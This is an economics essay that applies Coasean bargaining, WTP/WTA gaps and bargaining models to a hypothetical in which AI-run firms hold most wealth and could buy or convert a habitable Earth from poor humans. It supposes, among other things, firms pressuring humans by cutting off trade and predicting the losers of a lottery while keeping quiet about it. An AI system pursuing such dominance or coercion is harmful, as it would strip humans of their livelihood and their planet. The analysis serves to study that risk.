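# Coasean bargaining over a habitable Earth between poor humans and rich AI firms

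## Coase's result and the question of a habitable Earth

In Coasean bargaining, parties settle a conflict over a resource by negotiating a payment from one side to the other, without a tax or a regulation. It is named after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that when bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law favours at the start. Economists usually illustrate the idea with small disputes, such as those over a factory's smoke or a neighbour's cattle, but the reasoning isn't limited to them. Suppose that firms run by AI systems came to own most of the world's wealth and humans only a tiny share, and that these firms could gain by using Earth in ways that made it uninhabitable. If everyone were free to bargain, would Earth stay habitable?

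Whether humans would keep a habitable Earth depends partly on how much they can pay and whether they are the ones who have to pay. One could argue that they would keep it because a living planet matters more to them than one more industrial site could matter to anybody, but this infers how much people can pay from how much they care. One could also argue that they would lose it because the firms can outbid everyone, but this assumes that humans are the ones who have to pay.

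Habitability here means the physical conditions (temperature, air, water, the possibility of growing food) that let humans live on Earth without sealed life support. Conversion means putting Earth to industrial uses that end its habitability, and the AI economy means all AI-run firms together. Conversion would be an externality, an effect of one party's activity on another that no price reflects. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü 2025) uses the example of a non-smoker who has to breathe a smoker's smoke. The smoker pays for the cigarettes but not for the air. Likewise, a firm that overheated or fouled the atmosphere would pay for its land, machines and power, but its accounts would leave out the people who lost breathable air.

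### The rancher and the farmer

Before 1960, the standard remedy for externalities was the economist Arthur Pigou's proposal that the state tax activities that harm bystanders and subsidise activities that benefit them (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021, *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem*). In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that this approach hid half of the problem, because harm is reciprocal. If a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, stopping the machinery harms the confectioner and letting it run harms the doctor. The economic question is which harm is more serious.

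He worked this out with a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm. The crop sells for $1 a ton, and the yearly damage grows with the herd:

| Steers in the herd | Total crop loss | Loss added by the last steer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

If the rancher is liable for the damage, adding a third steer costs him an extra $3 in compensation, so he adds it only if it earns him more than that. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to cut the herd from three steers to two, up to $5 to cut it to one, and up to $6 to give up cattle altogether. Keeping the third steer then means forgoing $3, which costs the rancher as much as paying $3 in compensation.

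Coase did not specify what a steer earns. If the third steer earns $4, the rancher keeps it under both rules. When liable, he pays $3 in damages and has $1 left, and when not liable, he refuses the farmer's offer of $3 because the steer earns more. If the steer earns $2, he gives it up under both rules. When liable, he would lose $1 by keeping it, and when not liable, he accepts between $2 and $3 from the farmer to get rid of it. The liability rule therefore affects who pays whom but not the number of cattle. The farmer would never offer more than $9 a year, because a fence would give him the same protection for that price.

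Another part of Coase's article is more relevant to a habitable Earth. Coase supposed that a farmer grows a crop worth $12 at a cost of $10, for a profit of $2, and that a rancher's cattle do $3 of damage to it. If the rancher is liable, he will pay anything under $3 for a promise not to plant, and the farmer will accept anything over $2, so they make a deal and the field goes out of cultivation. If the rancher is not liable, the field goes out of cultivation without a deal. The farmer can offer at most $2 to be rid of the cattle, which a rancher whose herd is worth more than $3 to him will refuse, and the $9 of crop the cattle leave does not cover the $10 it costs to grow. The farmer gives up the field under both rules, but he is paid for it only if the rancher is liable.

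In the example this is no tragedy, because the farmer can use his labour and seed in another field. Coase made a similar point about a smoky factory that does $100 of damage a year. A device costing $90 would stop the smoke, but if the neighbours could move away for $40, moving would be $50 cheaper. He did not discuss a case in which there is nowhere else to farm or live. Applying his argument to habitability means asking what happens to it when leaving is impossible or enormously expensive.

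Many economists disliked the idea of reciprocal harm from the start. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020), a history of the debate, quotes William Baumol's complaint that on this reasoning "the murder victim too, is then always an accessory to the crime". E. J. Mishan denied that a law protecting people from noise or dirty air in itself reduces anyone else's welfare. Medema replies that Coase's result only compares what happens when victims must pay with what happens when they need not, and does not recommend making them pay. This defence is fair but limited. A firm's forgone profit and humanity's lost planet can both be costs in the same calculation without having the same claim to legal protection.

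Lawyers call the right at issue an entitlement. In a pollution case, according to *The Truth About Property Rules* (2010), a court can give the factory a right to pollute or give the homeowners a right to be free from pollution. Here the entitlement is either the humans' right to a habitable Earth or the firms' right to convert it.

### Two claims and four conditions

Coase never stated a theorem, and the name "Coase theorem" comes from a 1966 textbook by his colleague George Stigler. Medema counts dozens of versions since, many inconsistent with one another. He finds two claims in Coase's original work. The efficiency claim is that bargaining leads to an efficient outcome, and the invariance claim is that it leads to the *same* outcome whoever starts with the entitlement. The two are easy to confuse because the rancher example supports both.

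For Coase, an efficient outcome maximises the value of production "as measured by the market", though he added that a real choice between social arrangements should rest on broader grounds. Later economists mostly use Pareto efficiency instead. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. This standard is easy to meet. Even a world in which one party owns everything is Pareto efficient, as long as giving anything up would make that party worse off.

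Medema's statement of the theorem separates an efficiency claim from an invariance claim. The efficiency claim is that if people are rational and transaction costs are zero, they will allocate resources efficiently, however the law first distributes the rights. The invariance claim is that the efficient allocation will be the same under every initial distribution of rights. In addition to rationality and zero transaction costs, it requires that people's utility functions be "uniformly affine", which rules out wealth effects, and that their wealth not constrain the values they can register.

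Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other parties, bargaining with them and enforcing the deal. Medema also includes the cost of missing information, so in a world without transaction costs everyone knows everything relevant about everyone else. No such world exists. Billions of people could not bargain with many firms for free, and they might have good reason to doubt that anyone would enforce the deal. Even if they could do all of this at no cost, the two conditions about wealth would still fail, so there would be no assurance that Earth's fate is the same whoever holds the entitlement.

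A wealth effect is a change in what someone would pay or accept caused by being richer or poorer. If two people dislike traffic noise equally, the richer one will still pay more for a quiet street. Wealth effects hardly matter for most rights, because owning the right does not make anyone noticeably richer. But if humans held the right to a habitable Earth and the AI economy wanted it, that right would probably be worth many times more than all their other property. Whether humans held it would therefore determine whether they were rich or poor, and so change the price they would put on it.

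The wealth constraint is simpler. A patient who would give anything for a million-dollar drug but has ten thousand dollars can offer only ten thousand, so market demand doesn't reflect how much more the drug is worth to them.

Economists state both points with two measures. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a party would give up to get or keep something it has no right to. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least it would take to give up something it has a right to. Coase's reasoning, as Deryugina and colleagues point out, depends on the two being equal. They are equal for his farmer because he grew his crop to sell, so three tons of it are worth $3 to him whether he is paying to save them or being paid for their loss. WTP and WTA may be very different for a person who lives on the land as well as farming it.

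Deryugina and colleagues also reproduce a short textbook proof that shows where wealth drops out of the calculation. Let *x* be the amount of the harmful activity, F(*x*) its value in money to the firm, and V(*x*) the value in money that the victim puts on living with that amount. The firm's well-being is F(*x*) plus its wealth, and the victim's is V(*x*) plus the victim's wealth. Left alone, the firm picks the level *x*\* that maximizes F(*x*). The efficient level maximizes F(*x*) + V(*x*).

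If the victim holds the entitlement, the firm will pay at most what it gains over having no activity, which is F(*x*) − F(0). A victim who charges that much picks *x* to maximise

V(*x*) + F(*x*) − F(0).

If the firm holds the entitlement, the victim has to make up what the firm loses by stopping short of *x*\*, which is F(*x*\*) − F(*x*), and so picks *x* to maximise

V(*x*) + F(*x*) − F(*x*\*).

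The two expressions differ only in the constant at the end, so the same *x* maximises both, and only the size and direction of the payment change. This is a simple case of the invariance claim, and it holds here because of two implicit assumptions. The first is that V is the same function for a rich victim and a poor one, and the second is that the victim has enough money to pay F(*x*\*) − F(*x*).

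Neither assumption is outlandish in ordinary cases. Coase later wrote, in a passage Medema quotes, that income effects "will normally be so insignificant that they can be safely neglected". Parties short of cash can often borrow. If stopping the pollution raises a farmer's profits by more than the payment, he can repay the loan from the extra profit. But people who pay to keep living somewhere may earn nothing extra with which to repay a loan. Medema also cites the legal economist Steven Shavell, who expects invariance to hold, at least approximately, where the subjective value of the right is not large relative to the parties' assets. A poor humanity's right to a habitable Earth is about as far from that case as possible, because its subjective value would far exceed humanity's other assets.

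None of this refutes the theorem. Medema views it as a benchmark for identifying which of its conditions a real case breaks, not as a prediction or a policy tool, since no real situation meets those conditions. Here, the efficiency claim could hold in principle while the invariance claim fails. Earth might stay habitable or become uninhabitable depending on who holds the entitlement, and a Paretian economist could call both outcomes efficient.

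### What kind of good habitability is

Habitability also differs from a crop in two ways unrelated to wealth. First, everyone on Earth shares it. A farmer can fence his own field, but nobody can buy a tolerable global climate for one household alone. Second, habitability is necessary for life. People who lose a crop can buy food elsewhere, but people who lose the conditions for growing any food will die without some artificial replacement.

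The rancher and the farmer can bargain over one steer at a time because each additional steer destroys a little more of the crop. Damage to habitability may instead have a threshold. A good deal of industrial activity might do modest harm, and a little more might push temperatures or air quality past what human bodies and crops can stand. Activity beyond that point does no further harm because nobody is left to harm. Economists call a damage curve of this shape a nonconvexity. Medema recounts how David Starrett showed in 1972 that a market in pollution rights can then fail to reach any equilibrium. Adam Gifford replied in 1978 that parties who bargain at no cost need not move in small steps, and can agree to go straight to a better arrangement if they know it exists. A threshold therefore does not defeat the efficiency claim by itself, but it does mean that the important bargain is over the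 whole of habitability, since restraint that still lets activity cross the threshold saves nothing.

Restoring habitability would also be hard. A farmer who accepts a bad price for leaving a field unplanted loses money for a year but can plant again in the spring. A planet that has lost its forests, soils and most of its species does not recover when the contract ends, and the people who might have renegotiated may no longer be there.

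The AI economy could physically conflict with habitability in several ways. One is waste heat. Almost all the energy that computers and factories use ends up as heat, which Earth gets rid of only by radiating it into space. A large enough industry running on nuclear power, or on sunlight collected in orbit, would therefore warm the surface even if it emitted no greenhouse gases. Solar panels, mines and industrial plants could also spread over the farmland and forest that feed people and support other life. Firms and humans might also come into dispute over the air. Oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, and machines do not breathe it, so firms might prefer a different atmosphere, or they might release gases that humans cannot tolerate. At a small scale, all of these are familiar kinds of pollution or land use, which courts and regulators already deal with. They would amount to conversion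 only at a very large scale, and whether firms would ever find that scale worth its cost depends on what else they could do with their money.

### The assumptions behind the question

The question is about bargaining only if two conditions hold. First, several AI-run firms compete, so that no single owner decides everything and land, energy and equipment have market prices. Coase similarly assumed that his rancher and farmer sell in competitive markets. Second, the firms do not take Earth by force. A party that can seize something for nothing has no reason to pay for it, and the outcome would then depend on military strength, which Coase's argument does not address.

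Bargaining also requires some working law. Coase insisted that unless the law first settles whether the rancher is liable, neither side has anything definite to sell. Deryugina and colleagues found that in real environmental disputes, disagreement over whether the polluter had the right to do harm was a major reason the parties ended up in court instead of striking a deal. In the hypothetical case, the law has to recognise the property and contracts of both humans and firms, and it has to give the entitlement over Earth's habitability to one side or the other, but it need not be wise or kind to humans.

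## How the outcome depends on who holds the right

A simple model shows how much the outcome can depend on who holds the right when one side is poor. In the model, humanity and the AI economy each act as a single bargainer, and they negotiate at no cost and with full information. Only the holder of the right changes from case to case. Nobody has measured what a habitable Earth is worth to either side, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

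### A model with two bargainers

Suppose humans have a yearly income of *m* and spend *x*. On a habitable Earth, their well-being is ln(*x*), the natural logarithm of their spending. Each doubling of spending adds the same amount to well-being, so an extra dollar matters more to the poor than to the rich.

After conversion, humans' well-being is ln(*x* − *s*) − *d*, where *s* is the yearly cost of artificial habitats, the sealed or off-world living space needed to replace Earth's air, water and warmth. The term *d* is the loss of things the habitats do not replace, such as open country and the freedom to walk outside. If e^*d* is 5, humans would need five times their old spending, plus the cost of the habitats, to be as well off as before.

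If humans hold the entitlement, their WTA is the payment that leaves them exactly as well off after conversion as they were before it:

ln(*m* + WTA − *s*) − *d* = ln(*m*), which gives WTA = *m*(e^*d* − 1) + *s*.

If the firms hold it, humans who pay nothing end up with ln(*m* − *s*) − *d*. Their WTP is the payment at which keeping Earth habitable is no better for them than that:

ln(*m* − WTP) = ln(*m* − *s*) − *d*, which gives WTP = *m* − (*m* − *s*)e^(−*d*).

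Suppose *m* is 10, *s* is 4 and e^*d* is 5. The units could be trillions of dollars a year, but only the proportions matter. After conversion, humans would need 50 to spend, plus 4 for habitats, to be as well off as they are now with 10. They already have 10, so their WTA is 44. If the firms convert Earth without paying, humans have 6 left after buying habitats, which is worth only as much to them as 1.2 would be on a habitable Earth. They would therefore pay up to 8.8 to prevent conversion.

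Now suppose conversion is worth 20 a year to the firms. To them this is money like any other, so they value it at 20 whether they are buying or selling the right. If humans hold the right, the firms will offer at most 20, humans will refuse anything under 44, and Earth stays habitable. If the firms hold the right and nothing else changes, humans will offer at most 8.8, the firms will refuse anything under 20, and they convert Earth.

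Who holds the right decides the outcome whenever conversion is worth between 8.8 and 44 to the firms. Below 8.8, humans would buy the right if they lacked it, and above 44, they would sell it if they had it. The invariance claim holds only in those two ranges.

The table shows whether humans would do better under the firms' rule if they cared more about Earth. It keeps *m* at 10, *s* at 4 and the firms' gain at 20, and changes only the loss that habitats do not repair.

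| e^*d* | WTP | WTA | If the firms hold the right | If humans hold the right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Firms convert Earth | Humans sell |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | Firms convert Earth | Humans sell |
| 5 | 8.8 | 44 | Firms convert Earth | Earth stays habitable |
| 100 | 9.94 | 994 | Firms convert Earth | Earth stays habitable |

In the first row habitats replace everything that matters, so humans lose only the 4 they spend on them. WTP and WTA are then equal, as they were for Coase's farmer. As the loss grows, WTA grows without limit, but WTP only approaches 10, which is all that humans have. Under the firms' rule humans lose Earth in every row. Whenever conversion is worth more to the firms than humanity's whole income, humans cannot outbid them, however much they value the planet.

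Humans with the same preferences but a higher income could keep the planet. With e^*d* at 5, they would have to earn 24, somewhat more than twice what the poorer humans earn, before they would offer 20. If humans earned less than 4, they could not afford habitats, so uncompensated conversion would kill them. They would offer everything they had to prevent it, but that would still be too little.

Being richer would not close the gap between the two measures, however. In this model, WTA is e^*d* times WTP at any income above *s*, so extra income raises both in the same proportion.

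Some defenders of the theorem reply that once the law has fully specified a right, it cannot take that right away without full compensation, which leaves nobody poorer. Medema reports this argument, and it holds in the model. Suppose that humans start with the right and that a legislature transfers it to the firms but pays humans their full WTA of 44. Humans now have 54, and at that income they would pay up to 44 to keep Earth habitable. The firms would accept anything over 20, so humans buy the right back and Earth stays habitable.

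Humans bid only 8.8 because they are poor without the right. But the defence covers only the transfer of an existing right. If the law had never recognised a human right to a habitable Earth, nobody would owe humans the 44, and they would have to bid from an income of 10.

### Why both outcomes are efficient

Both outcomes in the model are Pareto efficient, meaning that neither side could be made better off without making the other worse off. When humans hold the right, Earth stays habitable, because converting it is worth only 20 to the firms and humans would need at least 44 to accept. When the firms hold the right, they convert Earth, because they would lose 20 by not doing so and humans' whole income is too small to compensate them. The prediction that costless bargaining will be efficient is therefore correct in both cases, but it does not settle whether humans keep the planet.

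The economist E. J. Mishan raised this objection early. Medema traces it to a 1965 footnote and illustrates it with a pollution victim who demands more to put up with dirty air than he would pay to get rid of it. In *Pareto Optimality and the Law* (1967), Mishan described a non-smoker who would pay at most $20 for a smoking ban but would want at least $22 to give it up once he had it.

Mishan (1974), in *The Economics of Disamenity*, uses the example of a habitual smoker and a person allergic to smoke who have to share a one-room cabin for a night. If the law allows smoking, the non-smoker will pay up to $40 for clean air, but the smoker wants at least $50 to abstain, so the smoking continues. If the law forbids smoking without everyone's consent, the smoker will pay only $45 for permission, because losing the right has made him worse off. The non-smoker wants at least $50, so the air stays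 clean. Under either law, no deal would benefit both people, and Mishan concluded that "what is optimal depends upon the law".

Mishan invented the sums in his cabin example, and the difference between them is small. He thought the difference would grow with the size of the harm, because a large harm changes how well off its victims are, and so how much they would offer to avoid it or demand to accept it. The same airport could count as an improvement where the law tolerates noise and as a loss where the law forbids it. Losing a habitable Earth is the extreme case. In the model, humans live on 10 if they hold the right and on the equivalent of 1.2 if they don't.

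Samuels (1974) argued more generally in *The Coase Theorem and the Study of Law and Economics* that "there is no unique relevant optimum." Efficiency, he argued, always presupposes an earlier distribution of rights, because rights and wealth determine whose preferences carry weight in the market. The theorem is wrong if it means that any assignment of rights leads to the same allocation, and it adds nothing to the idea of Pareto efficiency if it means only that different assignments lead to different but equally efficient allocations.

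Samuels also noticed that the theorem can be used to argue for changing who holds rights, though its supporters tended to cite it in favour of leaving things as they were. If the assignment of rights makes no difference to efficiency, legislators can assign them for other reasons without losing efficiency. The model supports a version of this argument, even though the invariance claim fails there. Giving humans the right leads to an efficient outcome, so Pareto efficiency is no reason to deny it to them.

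Environmental economists quarreled for a long time over what the other reasons might be. *Non-welfarism in the Early Debates over the Coase Theorem* (Medema 2021) describes how Mishan at first largely accepted Coase's result, then turned against it as economists came to treat externalities mainly as pollution. Mishan granted that the claims of polluter and victim "are indeed Pareto symmetric" but held that they "may not be ethically symmetric". He proposed "amenity rights", under which whoever causes the noise or dirt has to compensate the people who suffer from it. In the model, this amounts to giving humans the entitlement, so the firms must pay them at least 44 or leave Earth alone.

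Tony Chisholm, Cliff Walsh and Geoffrey Brennan, whom Medema also discusses, replied in 1974 that the victims were not entirely innocent. They argued that firms pollute because consumers pay them to, so it is reasonable to consider charging consumers for part of the cost. This argument is somewhat persuasive against a motorist who complains about a refinery, but much less so against humans who own a tiny share of all wealth, because most of the demand that led the firms to convert Earth would then come from other firms.

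In 1973, H. H. Liebhafsky instead compared people to tenants for life, who may use the environment but not ruin it for those who come after them, and he thought that people in government should act as trustees. The two-party model leaves out later generations. Its income of 10 belongs to people now alive, and people not yet born can neither bid for Earth nor refuse to sell it.

### Income, substitutes and the gap between the two prices

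A person's income caps what they can offer to pay for a habitable Earth (WTP), but not the compensation they would accept for losing it (WTA), because the firms would pay that compensation.

For most of what people buy, the most they would pay for a benefit is close to the least they would accept to forgo it. In *Consumer's Surplus without Apology*, Robert Willig (1976) worked out how far the two amounts can differ when the price of a good changes. As a rough rule, the gap, as a share of the benefit, equals the benefit's share of the person's income multiplied by the income elasticity of demand (the percentage by which demand for the good rises when income rises by 1 per cent). If cheaper bread is worth 2 per cent of a family's income and the elasticity is one, the two amounts differ by about 2 per cent, which is small enough for an economist to ignore.

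In 1980, Alan Randall and John Stoll extended this kind of result from changes in price to changes in quantity, such as when a government adds a park or a firm removes a forest. Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that the gap is not always small for changes in quantity, as many economists had concluded. It depends on the income elasticity divided by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other goods can replace the one in question. If almost nothing can replace it, the divisor is close to zero and the gap can be very large, even for a perfectly rational person.

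In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, Horowitz and McConnell (2000) reason that if a good has many substitutes, its owner can replace most of what he loses by giving it up, so he will not ask for much more than he would have paid. If it has few substitutes, he cannot make up for losing it, even though gaining it may be only moderately valuable.

Willig's and Hanemann's results are compatible because they cover different cases. Habitability fits Hanemann's case for two reasons. First, even on the lower measure, it is worth 88 per cent of humans' income in the model, whereas Willig's rule works best for benefits worth a few per cent. Second, its only substitute is the artificial habitat. The better the habitats are, the closer humanity comes to the top row of the earlier table, where the two measures are equal and the entitlement affects only who pays.

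At the other extreme, perhaps no sum would be enough. *Loss of Substitutability*, a theoretical note, finds that when a good has only imperfect substitutes, standard theory can imply that people would demand infinite compensation for losing it. Theories of loss aversion, in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, imply a finite demand. The logarithmic model always gives a finite WTA because it assumes that enough money can make up for any *d*. Anyone who thinks no amount of money could make up for the end of a living planet should reject that assumption. If humanity did not hold the right, the result would be the same as before, because humanity could still offer no more than 10.

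Substitutes also explain why today's prices are a poor measure of what habitability is worth. Mishan illustrated this with aircraft noise. When an airport disturbs a single district, houses there become cheaper than houses in quiet districts, and the difference measures the harm to residents. If the noise spreads to every district, the difference shrinks and may disappear, although everyone is worse off than before. Similarly, breathable air does not raise the price of one plot of land on Earth over another, because every plot has it.

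### What experiments have found

To compare willingness to accept (WTA) with willingness to pay (WTP), researchers typically give some subjects a good, such as a coffee mug, and ask what they would sell it for, then ask other subjects what they would pay for one. Horowitz and McConnell analysed 201 such comparisons from 45 studies. The goods included chocolates, hunting licences, sandwiches contaminated with pathogens and the siting of nuclear waste. On average, WTA was about seven times WTP, and it was equal to or lower than WTP in fewer than 5 per cent of the comparisons.

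| Kind of good | Comparisons | Average WTA divided by WTP | Extra WTP per extra dollar of income that this ratio implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public and non-market goods | 46 | 10.4 | $0.90 |
| Health and safety | 32 | 10.1 | $0.90 |
| Ordinary private goods | 59 | 2.9 | $0.66 |
| Lotteries | 25 | 2.1 | $0.52 |

The order of the rows fits Hanemann's theory, because clean air and safety have fewer substitutes than mugs do, but the sizes of the gaps between WTA and WTP are harder to explain. The last column uses a relation that the economist Robert Sugden derived. In standard theory, an extra dollar of income raises a person's WTP by roughly 1 − WTP/WTA dollars. If someone wants three times as much for a mug as he would pay for it, and wealth is the reason, he should be willing to spend $67 of a $100 lottery prize on mugs, which nobody would do.

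Horowitz and McConnell then compared these implied figures with the differences the same studies had measured between richer and poorer subjects. In a study by Hoehn and Loomis, the ratio implied that WTP would rise by 80 cents for each extra dollar of income, but the measured rise was about 0.04 cents. Where income elasticities could be compared, the implied elasticity was at least 75 times the measured one. Wealth therefore explains almost none of the gap in these experiments. Horowitz and McConnell leave open whether standard theory misdescribes people's preferences or surveys elicit them poorly.

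People often demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. A common explanation is the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for a thing simply because one owns it. Some studies suggest that this effect is smaller than the average gap implies, at least for ordinary goods. In *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren, Shin and colleagues, 1994), subjects traded repeatedly. Willingness to pay and willingness to accept converged for sweets and mugs, but the gap persisted for a reduction in health risk, which has no close substitute. *A New Meta-Analysis on the WTP/WTA Disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) covered more studies and found that willingness to accept averaged a little over three times willingness to pay, again with much larger gaps for environmental goods than for ordinary ones.

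The figures for public goods are the closest to habitability, but they are hard to trust. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods*, a study of wetland conservation in northern Quebec, attributes part of the gaps found in earlier studies to experimental design, including questions that gave people no incentive to answer truthfully. Someone who says he would want a million dollars for a wetland loses nothing by exaggerating if he knows that nobody will pay him or drain it.

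None of these experiments can measure how much of the gap over Earth would come from wealth and how much from ownership. In the model, the whole fivefold gap comes from wealth and the lack of good substitutes, since the formulas contain no endowment effect. Sugden's relation holds exactly in the model, so humans would put 80 cents of every extra dollar into keeping Earth habitable. That figure would be absurd for a mug, but it is believable for people already offering nearly nine-tenths of their income to keep living where they live.

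An endowment effect would raise WTA further. Ordinary goods give a rough idea of its size, because wealth barely affects their ratios of WTA to WTP, which run from about one to three. If ownership doubled what humans would accept, WTA would rise from 44 to 88, or ten times WTP. Wealth and poor substitutes would account for a factor of five and ownership for a factor of two. Firms that valued conversion at 60 would pay 44 for the right but not 88.

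If the firms held the right, the endowment effect could help humans very little. People may well feel that Earth is theirs whatever the law says, but the feeling does not add to their income, so it could raise their offer from 8.8 to 10 at most.

### What poor households pay for clean water

*Spring Cleaning* (Kremer, Leino and colleagues, 2011) provides some direct evidence of what very poor people pay for an environmental good that protects their lives. It reports a randomised trial in rural Kenya, where many families fetch water from natural springs. Workers sealed off the source at randomly chosen springs so that the water ran out of a pipe instead of through an open pool. Faecal contamination at the springs fell by 66 per cent, and diarrhoea in children fell by about a quarter.

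Kremer and colleagues then worked out what the cleaner water was worth to the families from how much farther they walked to reach a protected spring, putting a price on the extra time. The result was far below both the value families gave in surveys and the value health planners place on such gains.

These parents' low WTP does not show that they cared little about their children's health. Greenstone and Jack (2015), in *Envirodevonomics*, ask why people in poor countries put up with such bad air and water. One of their explanations is that a person's WTP for a small improvement equals the well-being it adds divided by the well-being that an extra dollar would add. An extra dollar adds a great deal for a family short of food, so the family's WTP is low even if the improvement would add a lot to its well-being.

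Greenstone and Jack also point to market failures, such as the lack of credit, which would keep a family's payments below even this level. A family might also not know how much of its children's illness the water causes. The Kenyan figure therefore does not measure the effect of poverty alone.

Kriström and Riera, whose work Horowitz and McConnell summarise, found that in European studies poorer people offered a larger share of their income for environmental improvements than richer people did. By contrast, Kremer and colleagues read their results as a sign that demand for health rises steeply with income. They may both be right, since few Europeans are as poor as a family that draws its water from a spring in rural Kenya. The model matches the European pattern, since humans would give up 88 per cent of an income of 10 to keep Earth habitable, but only 81 per cent of an income of 100.

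Poor humans can be outbid even when they have a larger share of their income at stake, because their income limits what they can bid. In the model, humans have an income of 10 and bid 8.8 to avoid a loss as bad for them as losing 88 per cent of it. If the AI economy earned 1,000 a year, the firms would outbid them for a gain worth 2 per cent of that income, because they could bid up to 20.

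## When a poor humanity would rationally sell

The right to a habitable Earth protects humans only while they prefer keeping it to selling it. Suppose they hold it and conversion would be worth 30 a year to the AI economy. In the two-bargainer model, with *s* at 4 and e^*d* at 5, a humanity with an income of 10 wants at least 44 and refuses, while one with an income of 5 wants at least 24 and sells.

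The poorer humans care just as much about forests and open air, since *d* is the same for both. But an extra dollar adds twice as much to their well-being, so they need fewer dollars to make up for the same loss. If the firms offer 30, humans sell at any income below 6.5. A humanity with almost no income would sell for little more than 4, the cost of the habitats.

### Where the price would fall

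Any yearly payment between 24 and 30 would leave both sides better off, and Coase's argument does not pick one. A common way to pick one is the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, which chooses the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For a payment *P*, that product is

[ln(1 + *P*) − ln(25)] × (30 − *P*),

because humans with an income of 5 have 1 + *P* to spend after paying for habitats, and need 25 to be as well off as before. The product is largest when *P* is about 26.9. Humans would then have 27.9 to spend, which is worth as much to them as 5.6 would be on a habitable Earth. They would have given up the planet for the equivalent of a 12 per cent rise in income.

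Human impatience would lower the price. In Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, two sides take turns making offers, and the side that minds delay less gets more of the gain. Poor people usually mind delay more because they have few savings to live on while they hold out. If humans discounted the future three times as fast as the firms did, and offers followed one another quickly, the price would drop to about 25.5.

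A worse fallback for humans could lower the price further. Suppose the firms could cut humans' income from 5 to 4 by refusing to trade with them until they sold. Humans would then accept as little as 19, and Nash's solution would give a price of about 24.2. That is barely above the 24 they would have required before the threat, so they would lose nearly all their gain from the sale.

### When no price is enough

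In the logarithmic model, Earth always has a price, because enough doublings of spending will make up for any loss. Economists often use bounded utility instead, in which extra spending always increases well-being but can never raise it above a ceiling.

A simple example sets well-being at −1/*x* on a habitable Earth and at −1/(*x* − *s*) − *k* after conversion, where *k* is the loss that habitats do not repair. The values are negative, but only the differences between them matter. As spending rises, −1/*x* climbs towards zero and never reaches it. Humans with an income of *m* will sell for *P* if

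−1/(*m* + *P* − *s*) − *k* ≥ −1/*m*.

Let *s* be 4 and *k* be 0.05. Humans with an income of 10 have a well-being of −0.1. After conversion, they would need 20 to spend, plus 4 for habitats, to return to −0.1. They already have 10, so they sell for 14. Humans with an income of 20 start at −0.05. Conversion lowers their well-being by 0.05, so the rest of the expression would have to reach zero to compensate, which no finite payment can achieve. Humans with an income of 20 or more therefore never sell.

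| Humans' income | Lowest price, logarithmic utility | Lowest price, bounded utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 24 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 44 | 14 |
| 15 | 64 | 49 |
| 19 | 80 | 365 |
| 20 | 84 | No price |

Poor humans sell cheaply in both columns, but the price grows differently with income. With logarithmic utility it rises steadily, so a rich enough buyer can always meet it. With bounded utility it rises steeply until, above a certain income, humans would not sell for any amount of money. The columns can't be compared row by row, because the values of *k* and *d* are not linked.

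The same choice of function matters a great deal in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which studies how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster growth. Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk each year of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. With utility of the form −1/*x*, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent.

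Jones also considers AI that immediately delivers infinite consumption. With logarithmic utility, any chance of extinction short of certainty would be worth taking, a result he finds unappealing. With −1/*x* utility, the highest acceptable chance is about 7 per cent. He made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off, so the contrast between the two functions is more informative than the percentages.

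Humans whose bounded utility led them to refuse to sell Earth for money might still trade it for medicine that extended their lives, if the extra years were worth living in a habitat. When Jones supposes that AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk in the bounded case with 10 per cent growth rises from about 5 to 29 per cent. Bounded utility limits how much spending can add in any one year, but longer life adds more years.

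### Sellers who would not survive

All of these prices apply only if humans live on in artificial habitats. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, considers a person whom a government project would kill at once and who cannot leave anything to heirs. No finite sum would compensate him, because "money is no good to him when he is dead". Likewise, if conversion would kill everyone and nobody could buy a place in a habitat, humans who held the right would not sell it for any finite sum.

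Broome's point is that life can have finite value even if no amount of money can compensate for losing it. He compares this to measuring losses in roses. Perhaps no number of roses would make up for a day of rain, but nobody would conclude that fine weather has infinite value. Money has the same weakness as a measure of death. A project that kills someone could still do enough good to be right, even if no adequate compensation exists.

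Owners who would not sell at any price were a problem for cost-benefit analysis, where a single infinite cost would rule out any project. They are less of a problem in bargaining, where they simply keep what they own. Whether humans would agree to conversion is a separate question from whether it would do more good than harm overall.

Mishan had tried to rescue cost-benefit analysis by pricing risks instead of deaths. People accept modest sums for small risks, so the total compensation is finite if nobody knows who will die. Broome replied with a series of cases. In one, a computer has already put the victims' names in a sealed box, and the project passes the cost-benefit test only if the box stays shut. In another, the government knows the names but hasn't told the victims. Broome also showed that Mishan's method ranks a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a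 single known person.

Suppose humanity sold Earth, the habitats had room for only 99 people in every 100, and a lottery after the sale decided who was left outside. Before the sale, everyone would face a 1 per cent risk of being left out and might accept a finite price for it. After the lottery, no payment would satisfy the losers. Broome would say that people accepted the earlier price only because they didn't know who would lose. That objection is strongest if the firms could already predict the losers and kept quiet about it, and weaker if the lottery was fair and everyone understood and agreed to it.

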